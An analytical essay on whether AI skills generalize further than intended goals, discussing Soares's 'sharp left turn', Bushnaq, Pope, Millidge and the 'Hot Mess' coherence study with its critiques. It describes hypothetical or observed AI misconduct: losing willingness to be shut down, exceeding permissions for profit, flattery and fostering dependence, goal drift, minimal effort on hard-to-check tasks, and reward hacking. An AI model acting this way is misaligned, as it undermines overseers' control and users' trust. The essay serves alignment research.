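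Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, in which a person picks the right goal from two candidates, also targets the goal. Their software produced the candidates by exploring 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected the coin on 65.42% of levels. That is about halfway between the standard agent and the one that pursued the chosen goal, so about half of the benefit came from the single human answer. The method can help only if the correct goal is among the candidates, and an agent that can't get past the obstacles would gain little from knowing it.

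Each of these remedies requires some access, before the agent is in use, to situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. For cases without such access, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. This could prevent either failure, because the expert supplies the right action whether the agent lacks the skill or has the wrong goal. But the agent has to notice that something has changed. It should easily flag an upside-down picture as unfamiliar, but it may miss a coin in a new place because the level looks almost the same as the ones it knows.

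## Whether skill outlasts the intended goal as systems improve

Most of the agents in these experiments were small networks that stopped learning after training. The pessimistic argument is mainly about more capable systems that can find new methods on their own. In its best-known version, the 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Alignment here means the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intended. If the prediction is right, capability failures will become rarer as systems improve, but goal misgeneralization won't.

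Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue goals described in English, allow certain characters to remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system's skills begin to extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering. The system keeps its trained habit of not underestimating how likely bad outcomes are, because that helps it succeed, but it loses its trained willingness to be shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". The system doesn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

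### A broad target and a narrow one

One premise of the argument is that training pushes systems toward general skill much more strongly than toward any particular goal. According to Soares, systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. But the goal is a "free parameter", meaning it can vary while the skill stays the same.

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the mechanism in his essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026). Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. General skill lowers many kinds of loss, so even a faulty training set-up can teach it. Suppose engineers want a model to memorise weather data but accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia. The model may be poor at reciting weather data, but it will know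 more than it did before.

The intended values are a much smaller target. People who rate a model's answers may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Better ratings would help with this, but they would not have helped in CoinRun, where every reward was already correct. Bushnaq also imagines a system with something like human empathy that has to work through ten million calculus problems. It might spend some of its time wondering whether it should be doing something better. A system without such concerns would score slightly higher, so training would favour it. Training could therefore select against good values even in the situations the designers planned for.

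*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured skill, shortcuts and safety together in models that could do authorised work or profit by exceeding their permissions. Training on the task alone made a model better at authorised work on new problems but also led to more profitable violations. Both effects carried over to a version of the tasks with different documents and tools. As Bushnaq would expect, the training taught useful skills and undesirable shortcuts together.

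But safety training carried over too. On 24 new tasks with different permissions, a safety-trained model committed fewer profitable violations than either the task-trained model or the original one. When the researchers gave it wider permissions, it used them and did nearly as much real work as the task-trained model. This suggests it had learned to respect the permissions it had, not just to avoid certain actions. The result counts against any general rule that values don't transfer when skills do. However, the alternative version of the tasks kept the same mechanics and the same meaning of authorisation, so the shift was far milder than the one Soares has in mind.

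Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, offers more informal evidence for the premise. Its author reports that models often aim for apparent success and "barely try" on very hard-to-check tasks, such as conceptual writing. Training that rewards only what a grader can see could produce this pattern. But these are one user's impressions, and poor conceptual writing may partly reflect a lack of skill. The author also thinks the two problems have partly separate causes.

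### The model that expects a 2

Bushnaq's second argument is that capable agents repair their skills but not their goals. Suppose a model has learned a correct general method for calculating logarithms, but has also learned to expect answers that begin with 2. This could happen if nearly all its training problems asked for the natural logarithm of a number between 8 and 20, because those logarithms all lie between 2 and 3.

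The model then needs the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.912, but writes 2.912. A simple check would expose the mistake, because raising e (about 2.718) to the power 2.912 gives roughly 18.4 instead of 50. If the model doesn't check, the error will affect whatever depends on the number, which in Bushnaq's example is code that models a suspension bridge in a storm. The code works badly, so the model traces the fault to the logarithm and repeats the calculation, ignoring its first instinct. It can correct the error even if its trainers didn't anticipate it, as long as it is trying to produce working code and can see that it has failed.

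Suppose trainers want a model to be nice, but the raters also reward some flattery. The model ends up valuing both actions that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this, but whether it sees a problem depends on its current values. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or combine the two into something new. It has no equivalent of failing code to show which of the two its trainers intended.

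Bushnaq finds the same difference in people. A student whose adrenaline surges during a maths test tries to stay calm, because the surge makes it harder to do well. But people who use contraception don't usually feel they need to correct their desire for sex, even though evolution favoured that desire because it led to children.

A capable agent therefore has a reason to correct a learned heuristic that hinders its goal, but it may keep one that is itself the goal. For example, a CoinRun agent might learn from its own results and judge them by how far right it got. If it jumped too late, it would lose ground and could correct its timing. But it would never count going right as a mistake, because going right is its standard of success. This weakens the optimistic argument, because a more capable system would be most likely to repair the failures that make a brittle policy ineffective.

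The argument requires an agent that can both detect its failures and change in response. The real CoinRun agents could do neither after training. KataGo, the Go program, remained vulnerable to new attacks even after further training, so exposing a skill's faults does not guarantee that they get fixed.

We may also be unable to tell whether a rule serves a goal or is part of one. The maze agent's channel for going up, for example, both helped it reach the cheese and drew it to the corner. If that agent could revise its own rules, we couldn't use Bushnaq's argument to predict whether it would keep the channel.

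Some goals give an agent a reason to correct its values. If an agent wants to do what its designers intended and learns that they dislike flattery, it has a reason to stop flattering people, just as it would to fix a miscalculated logarithm. Bushnaq agrees but replies that the trainers must first instil that desire, cleanly enough that it dominates the agent's decisions. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to instil this goal.

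*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides a partial test of whether agents correct their course. Language-model agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. Their instructions specified the right goal, so they could have checked their behaviour against it. This supports Bushnaq's claim, although the agents may have inferred from the record that a different goal now applied.

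*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents on multi-step tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agents broke some of these instructions much more readily than others. The study identifies three likely factors: how well the instruction fits the model's own values, pressure from an adversary, and the context that builds up during the work. If a model abandons an instruction to neglect security because it has learned to value security, its trained values have outlasted the instruction. This might count as drift to the user but as success to the model's developer.

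*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that such drift is harder to catch than an ordinary error because it develops gradually from actions that each look plausible. A check at the end may find it only after the agent has done a lot of work. An earlier supervising system dealt mainly with errors and repeated actions, which are easier to fix. This difference fits the contrast between faulty logarithms and faulty goals. But the paper proposes a second agent that learns to detect and correct drift, so a faulty goal that the first agent doesn't correct on its own may still be correctable from outside.

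### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's central analogy is with human evolution, which Langosco and colleagues also used as an example. Our distant ancestors couldn't reason about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an individual's genes in later generations, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. People can now reason about fitness, and have become capable enough to land on the Moon, but they are still motivated by these old proxies for fitness rather than by calculations about fitness itself.

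Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this history has specific causes that don't apply to AI. One is that learning is much faster than evolution. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection makes one per generation. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

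AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model. They don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design, so they have no such waste to eliminate. Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap.

Pope's other objection is that the human case doesn't fit goal misgeneralization, which requires a trained policy to meet new conditions. Each brain learns from its own experiences and rewards in the world it is born into, so modern people aren't ancient people who have moved into a new environment. Ancient and modern humans are more like two systems with the same design and different training data. The brain's reward system also never referred to genetic fitness, so it isn't surprising that people don't pursue it.

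The objection weakens the analogy considerably, but Pope goes further and concludes that evolution has no place in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we often understand a past case well enough to know that its exact mechanism won't recur. A reader of Pope's essay also asks why human abilities leapt again after the rise of farming, long after culture had begun to accumulate.

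Another version of the analogy avoids much of Pope's objection. Suppose a designer wrote the human genome much as a programmer writes the code for a learning system. The designer gave people a taste for sugar and saw that it worked well in Africa 100,000 years ago. The designer would be surprised to find people today eating ice cream and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. People created these options themselves, and AI systems that invent things could similarly surprise their programmers. This is a reason to expect surprises, but not necessarily disasters. People still like sweet food and most still want children, so the designer might consider the result a partial success.

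Pope also argues that alignment techniques should survive advances in capability. The essay lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and eleven technical advances, such as better ways to scale up training. Pope predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations. A new network design might disrupt some settings, but ordinary engineering should fix that. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, and worries more about AI systems that refine their own training data, since a model gets its values largely from data.

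This is a reasonable forecast for gradual progress, and researchers can test it one combination at a time. It is less informative about a sharp left turn, because most of the listed advances make training cheaper or more stable, and none gives a system a new ability to invent its own options.

### Knowing what people value

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge defends the opposite of Soares's claim, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. For example, most people oppose creating a super-plague, although they have no idea how to make one. A system that learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to outcomes it couldn't yet produce.

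Millidge points out that a reward model, which scores a model's outputs during training, is often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn about human values from the large amount of text in which people discuss them. A system that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.

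Millidge also cited the general struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting effectively is the harder problem. That evidence has since weakened. By March 2026, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* was describing widely used tools that complete multi-step coding tasks with minimal human oversight.

Most of Millidge's reasons concern whether a system knows what people value, and pessimists can accept that it does. Soares wrote in advance that a model's correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. Understanding genetic fitness doesn't make people pursue it, and a system could likewise understand human values without pursuing them. Similarly, the chess network's position evaluator usually favoured the winning move while its policy chose another.

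Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits. A policy that directly optimises against a reward model may also find inputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

A reader of an early version of Bushnaq's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* made a similar reply, arguing that language models probably already have a decent sense of human values because they need it to model the world. Ideally, the reader said, training would connect a model's behaviour to that concept, but current training more likely produces many special cases. The essay describes the more hopeful possibility that a few dozen examples could point a model toward what people mean by "good", but considers this a risky plan for superintelligent systems.

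Testing a model in several languages can help show whether it has learned a general value or a set of special cases. If its refusals depend on a general concept of harm, it should refuse the same harmful request in English and in Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safe behaviour learned in widely used languages often degrades in languages with little training text. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models to refuse only in English didn't make them safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

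In these failures, the model may have the right general value but not recognise that it applies. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that the models had robustly learned the boundary between safe and unsafe requests in English. It attributed the failures in other languages to a poor mapping onto that boundary.

Models are also less skilled in languages with little training text, so poor safety in those languages doesn't show that values carry over less well than skills do. A fair comparison has to measure both skill and safety. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* partly does this by recording how often attacks succeed and whether the model replies in the language of the prompt. In an 8-billion-parameter model, forcing the model to reply in the right language could reduce safety.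 The best combined results came from a 70-billion-parameter model, which is some evidence against the idea that safety always falls behind as models improve.

Such comparisons are rare. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* notes that research on how reinforcement learning generalizes has mostly studied agents' abilities rather than their values. Its maze agents had lasting preferences, which shows that goals can persist but doesn't show that the intended goal will.

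OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compared copies of a model trained on different documents about AI behaviour. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well-behaved actions and another on 230,000 documents about systems that choose harmful ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and scored about equally on science and programming tests.

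On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the model that had read about well-behaved systems did best and the one that had read about harmful systems did worst, as expected. In chat tests that were less like the documents, these two models scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those the model that had read about harmful systems did better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

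The effect of the documents therefore faded in less familiar situations, as pessimists would expect. But the models had much more training in skills than in values, so the study doesn't show that a skill would have spread further with the same amount of training. The researchers also say the documents may have been too few, at about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Scores on every chat test except the one about blackmail improved as the models received more training in maths, coding and reasoning. This is hard for the pessimists to explain, because that training was not about values and there was no obvious reason for it to improve behaviour if goals vary as freely as Soares suggests. The models may have become better at working out what each situation called for. They may also have become better at recognising a test, and the researchers didn't control for that.

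Good behaviour in conversation may not extend to action either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. This is a small-scale case of what Soares fears and a direct problem for anyone who infers an agent's values from its answers.

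### When people can still correct the goal

Optimists can reply that people provide the feedback Bushnaq says is missing. If trainers catch a model lying and penalise it, they change its behaviour, much as a failed prediction changes a belief. The model's values don't have to be self-correcting as long as people keep correcting them.

However, almost everything an agent does can reveal errors in its beliefs about the world, while people can correct only the behaviour they notice and understand. Penalising the lies that people catch may teach a model to be honest or to lie more carefully. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more*, an online discussion of the pessimistic argument, expects human approval to fail as a signal once a system optimises for it hard enough, but notes the standard reply that researchers may have found something better by then.

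In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) turn part of this dispute into a statistical question. They represent the designers' intention as a set of specific requirements and ask whether a system that meets the ones used in training will also meet others. Independent tests can provide rigorous evidence. By a standard calculation, if a system passes 300 requirements drawn at random from a large pool, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of the pool, because a system that failed 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

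The guarantee covers only requirements from that pool. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge two open problems, choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions and understanding when learning will extend to unseen requirements. A system that invents a new technology may face choices that nobody thought to cover in the pool.

The two sides therefore differ partly in how much independence they imagine the system having. A system can make open-ended progress if it can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Fixed rules determine which ideas work in chess or formal mathematics, but in business or engineering the system needs experiments and good judgement to find out. Each round gives it new options, so the system itself produces a distribution shift. Every round also tests its abilities, because bad plans fail, but tests its goals only if someone compares the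 results with what people want.

Millidge's argument is strongest when people take part in every round, because they only have to judge each new option and tell the system their opinion, not invent the options. Soares's argument becomes stronger if a system goes through many rounds alone. A goal that was clear enough for the old options may be ambiguous among the new ones, and the system could resolve the ambiguity in a way its designers would reject.

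It is disputed whether a system's obedience would survive changes in its own ideas and options. If it did, the system might use its inventiveness only on the task people gave it, and ask when it was unsure. But people who want AI to do most of the work won't want to review every step. They may also sometimes want a system to challenge their preferences, for example by arguing against dangerous virus research that governments are funding. Approval from those governments would then be a poor guide to whether the system was acting well.

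Better adherence to goals can also make an agent more dangerous. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that current agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long tasks limits the risk from deception and manipulation. Removing that weakness would make an agent with the intended goal more reliable, but it would also help an agent with a hidden wrong goal pursue it.

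## Whether language models err at random or consistently

An agent that can't pursue any goal steadily can't steadily pursue a wrong one. A small 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities pursue goals less steadily. Five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question about coherence covered several things, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does well on the first criterion because it does only one thing. A large company has many aims but may pursue each effectively. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people may see incoherence when they don't understand a clever entity's plans. The survey is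 therefore better evidence of how a few researchers think about coherence than of how coherence changes with intelligence.

In summer 2025, Sohl-Dickstein and other researchers tried to replace these opinions with measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks many times and checked whether the models made the same mistakes each time. The researchers compared consistent mistakes to the pursuit of a wrong goal and inconsistent ones to industrial accidents.

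### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a question has three options and A is correct. We can write the correct answer as y = (1, 0, 0), and an attempt that chooses B as f = (0, 1, 0). The squared error, |y − f|², is the sum of the squared differences between the two. If f̄ is the average of the model's answers, then:

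average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f̄ − f|²

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that always chooses B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Its average answer is also B, so all of the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

Suppose a model chooses A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Its error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1 on average. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the bias term is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The other 0.625 is variance, which makes its error-incoherence 0.625.

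Hägele and colleagues add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared error, but they report similar patterns with both.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all now several generations old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the programming problems, the team recorded which automated tests the model's code passed on each of 30 runs.

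The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, and on the programming problems it rose with the number of actions. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their answers are less consistent after longer reasoning. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate. The same was true of programming runs with more actions.

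*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this result may come from the questions rather than from anything that happens to a model as it reasons. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can support almost any of them. This objection weakens the claim about the cause, but errors would still be less consistent on tasks that need long reasoning.

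The team attributes this to small random deviations, which build up unless something corrects them. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of a random slip at each step has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without one, but only a 13% chance of completing 200. In one test, averaging helped correct such deviations. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. However, an agent acting in the world often can't average 32 attempts, because it can't undo its actions.

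Changing the settings to let models reason for longer also made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more room to notice and correct mistakes. This seems to conflict with the main result, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

### Whether larger models are less consistent

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

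Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed these data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) and argued that the measure could produce such a rise by itself. The main method averages a model's answers by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. On each attempt, the chosen option gets a probability of almost 1 and every other option gets about 10⁻¹². If a model chooses the correct option, A, eight times and B once, the average is about 0.05 for A and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for B. After rescaling, A has practically all the probability, so the average answer looks perfectly correct and the whole error counts as variance.

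Graham and colleagues used the original code to score four invented sets of nine answers. The middle column below shows these scores, and the last column shows the scores from the squared-error formula for the same answers.

| Answers (A is correct) | Error-incoherence, main method | Error-incoherence, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 A, 1 B | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 A, 8 B | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 A, 3 B, 2 C | 0.997 | 0.58 |
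| 3 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each gives its usual answer eight times out of nine, but the one that is usually right gets a much higher error-incoherence score. Squared error makes the scores less extreme but leaves them in the same order. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error-incoherence under squared error equals the proportion of answers it gets right. When such a model improves from 20% to 80% correct, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though it still makes the same mistake every time it is wrong.

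Similarly, across a whole set of questions, those that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the total error but not to the variance. As models improve, they get fewer questions wrong in this way, so variance makes up a larger share of the error even if their answers change less often.

Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures to the original answers: how widely the answers spread over the options, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. So larger models gave more consistent answers, even on hard questions. Where error-incoherence rose, it was because consistent mistakes shrank faster than inconsistent ones.

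### A model that learns to walk downhill

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current position (four numbers), b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the bowl. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The program took small steps of fixed size downhill, and the networks learned to predict each step from the current position. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

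The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. They conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. Because the networks always produced their most likely output, the variance seems to reflect differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts.

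The experiment shows that large networks can aim accurately before they act reliably, whereas pessimists expect a system to become skilled first and say it may have the wrong goal. But every training example led to the same lowest point, so the networks had no proxy to learn in its place. The smaller networks had more bias because they lost the path and stopped, not because they were heading somewhere else. The experiment doesn't show which target the networks would learn if two fitted the training data equally well.

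### The critique on LessWrong

This objection about bias comes from *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. RobertM argues that bias can result either from a model's inability to reach a goal or from a tendency to pursue a different one. RobertM accepts that errors became less consistent on longer tasks, but objects to how the paper and its accompanying blog post presented the other findings.

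One of RobertM's complaints is that a share of error doesn't measure its size. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all its error is variance, but that doesn't make it incompetent or harmless. Bias can also grow while error-incoherence rises. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.1, half of it from bias, and another has a total error of 1, a tenth of it from bias. The second model's errors are far less consistent, but its bias term is twice as large.

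One of the paper's authors replied that the model with tiny bias would still be in a much better position. If it pursued an unintended goal, different copies would probably pursue different ones, and the goal would probably change over time. The point about copies is reasonable, since copies with different goals would find it harder to work together. The point about time needs other evidence, because the measure compares the results of separate attempts.

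RobertM also complained that the abstract emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. The author answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main settings showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. However, those two were the 2023 survey and the experiment with small networks, and the evidence from actual language models was mixed.

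The team accepted some of the criticism. An author wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". An author also apologised for the sloppiness of the blog post. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent" and calls the link between incoherence and longer tasks its most robust finding. It also notes that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives. The revised abstract still suggests that future systems will cause accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

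A commenter on RobertM's post defended the reasoning behind this forecast. If skill generalizes further than the intended goal, a capable system should usually find the best way to reach whatever goal it has, so it should fail the same way each time, like the CoinRun agent. Inconsistent failures would be evidence against the pessimists. This test is fair in principle, but it requires situations in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions. Most of the benchmark questions require only a correct answer or working code, so a model could do well on them whatever goal it would pursue in other situations.

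The paper divides bias further into two parts, which also bear on this point:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what the designers intended

The team believed that the second part, reward misspecification, was negligible in its tasks. It expects both variance and the first part to shrink towards zero as models improve, so it worries that misspecification will dominate in systems trained on badly chosen rewards. The CoinRun failure belongs to the first part because the reward for the coin was correct, but more training with the coin in its usual place wouldn't remove it. In reply to RobertM, an author argued that a model trained to a perfect score would also match its training goal perfectly. Friedl and colleagues proved that a perfect score doesn't guarantee this match outside the training conditions if another goal earns the same score within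 them.

### Consistent incompetence and inconsistent skill

Bias and variance describe how often a failure repeats. Either can occur with either kind of failure, capability failure or goal misgeneralization, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Same result every time | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal misgeneralization** | A CoinRun agent always runs past the coin to the wall | A CoinRun agent always heads right but touches the coin by accident in 6 of 10 attempts |
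| **Capability failure** | A mouse with reversed controls always backs into the same wall | An agent that can't interpret the picture wanders at random |

Hägele and colleagues' interpretation fits the top left and bottom right cases. In the top right case, the agent pursues the same wrong goal on every attempt, but its error-incoherence is 0.6 if we score only whether it gets the coin. The mouse has an error-incoherence of 0, although it isn't pursuing anything effectively. The agents-and-devices test could help because it uses the path an agent takes as well as the result.

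A language model's consistent errors may come from ignorance. A model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time, even if its goal is to answer correctly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models made a total of 8,000 runs as agents. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of those its answer was wrong.

Misleading cues can also cause repeatable errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring reduced the share of responses with sound reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the models' explanations remained orderly and their answers consistent. The hatchlings that crawl steadily towards a lamp make a similar kind of error, but the simplest explanation for the models' errors is that they were still trying to solve the problem and reasoned badly.

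High variance doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill for a task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Models often left out a required step in one run but completed it in another run of the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, this was true of more than half the omitted steps.

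Success rates alone can hide this difference. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and Gemini on only 42.5%. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5% of model-task pairs in Toolathlon, a test of tool use, had mixed results. It treats these as failures of reliability, because the models had shown they could do the tasks. On Shah and colleagues' account, a model that succeeds only sometimes still has the capability, but its failures don't necessarily serve another goal.

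Good play sometimes requires variation. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. If researchers treated one move as the correct answer, a player following this strategy would appear highly inconsistent.

The measure also counts rare but repeated misconduct as variance. Suppose a model does what its designers want in 95 of 100 attempts and carries out the same harmful plan in the other five. Under squared error, with those two outcomes, its error-incoherence is 0.95, which could be read as random error even though all five failures are identical. Finding a hidden goal would require comparing the failures with one another as well as with the model's average behaviour.

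### Steady within one attempt

An agent could also choose a different wrong goal on each attempt and pursue it competently to the end, so its failures would vary widely between attempts. This matters most if a system runs for a long time without interruption, since a single attempt may then be enough to cause harm.

The commenter who defended the paper doubts that such an agent would be stable. If a random choice of words can change its goal between attempts, the goal may also change during a long task, and the agent would then work against itself. The doubt is reasonable, but researchers would have to follow the goal through each attempt to test it. One of the paper's authors accepted that consistency within an attempt is a separate property that the team hadn't studied.

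*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) followed individual attempts by a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at competition maths problems. Errors often appeared early, and the model then carried them forward through steps that each made sense locally. Sometimes it could still recover when it tried again from the same point. A model can therefore err consistently within one attempt even if another attempt would have gone differently. However, these were errors of reasoning, which fall far short of pursuing a wrong goal.

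### Newer models and deliberately misaligned ones

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, with a different method. They wrote 175 short questions to which conflicting answers should not be due to ambiguity or indifference. One example is whether someone who has had four beers and feels fine can drive home. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another.

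They measured the spread of the answers by entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

In the formula, pₖ is the fraction of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split evenly between two contradictory positions, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions.

The 16 ordinary chat models averaged H = 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. They gave compatible answers on all 20 attempts for 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. The researchers don't claim this proves the models coherent, because they designed the method to flag only obvious contradictions. The questions are short, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that errors become less consistent on long tasks.

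Models that other researchers had deliberately misaligned gave much less consistent answers. One, trained to write insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws, averaged H = 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. It gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was. Another was trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when asked who the user was as when asked who it was.

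Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for systems with wrong goals, so these contradictions make it harder to say which goal, if any, the models have. The training may also have made them less capable. The model trained on insecure code scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school maths, and one trained to exploit flawed scoring rules scored 20 points lower. These two models were the least consistent. But the Hitler model scored as well as the original, so a model can contradict itself about who it is without getting worse at maths.

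## How much harm each kind of failure does

Even if learned rules break after a shift, the optimistic argument holds only if a system that has lost its skill does little damage.

### A crash without a wrong goal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. A car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres.

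The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before slowing down, a delay Uber had built in because of false alarms.

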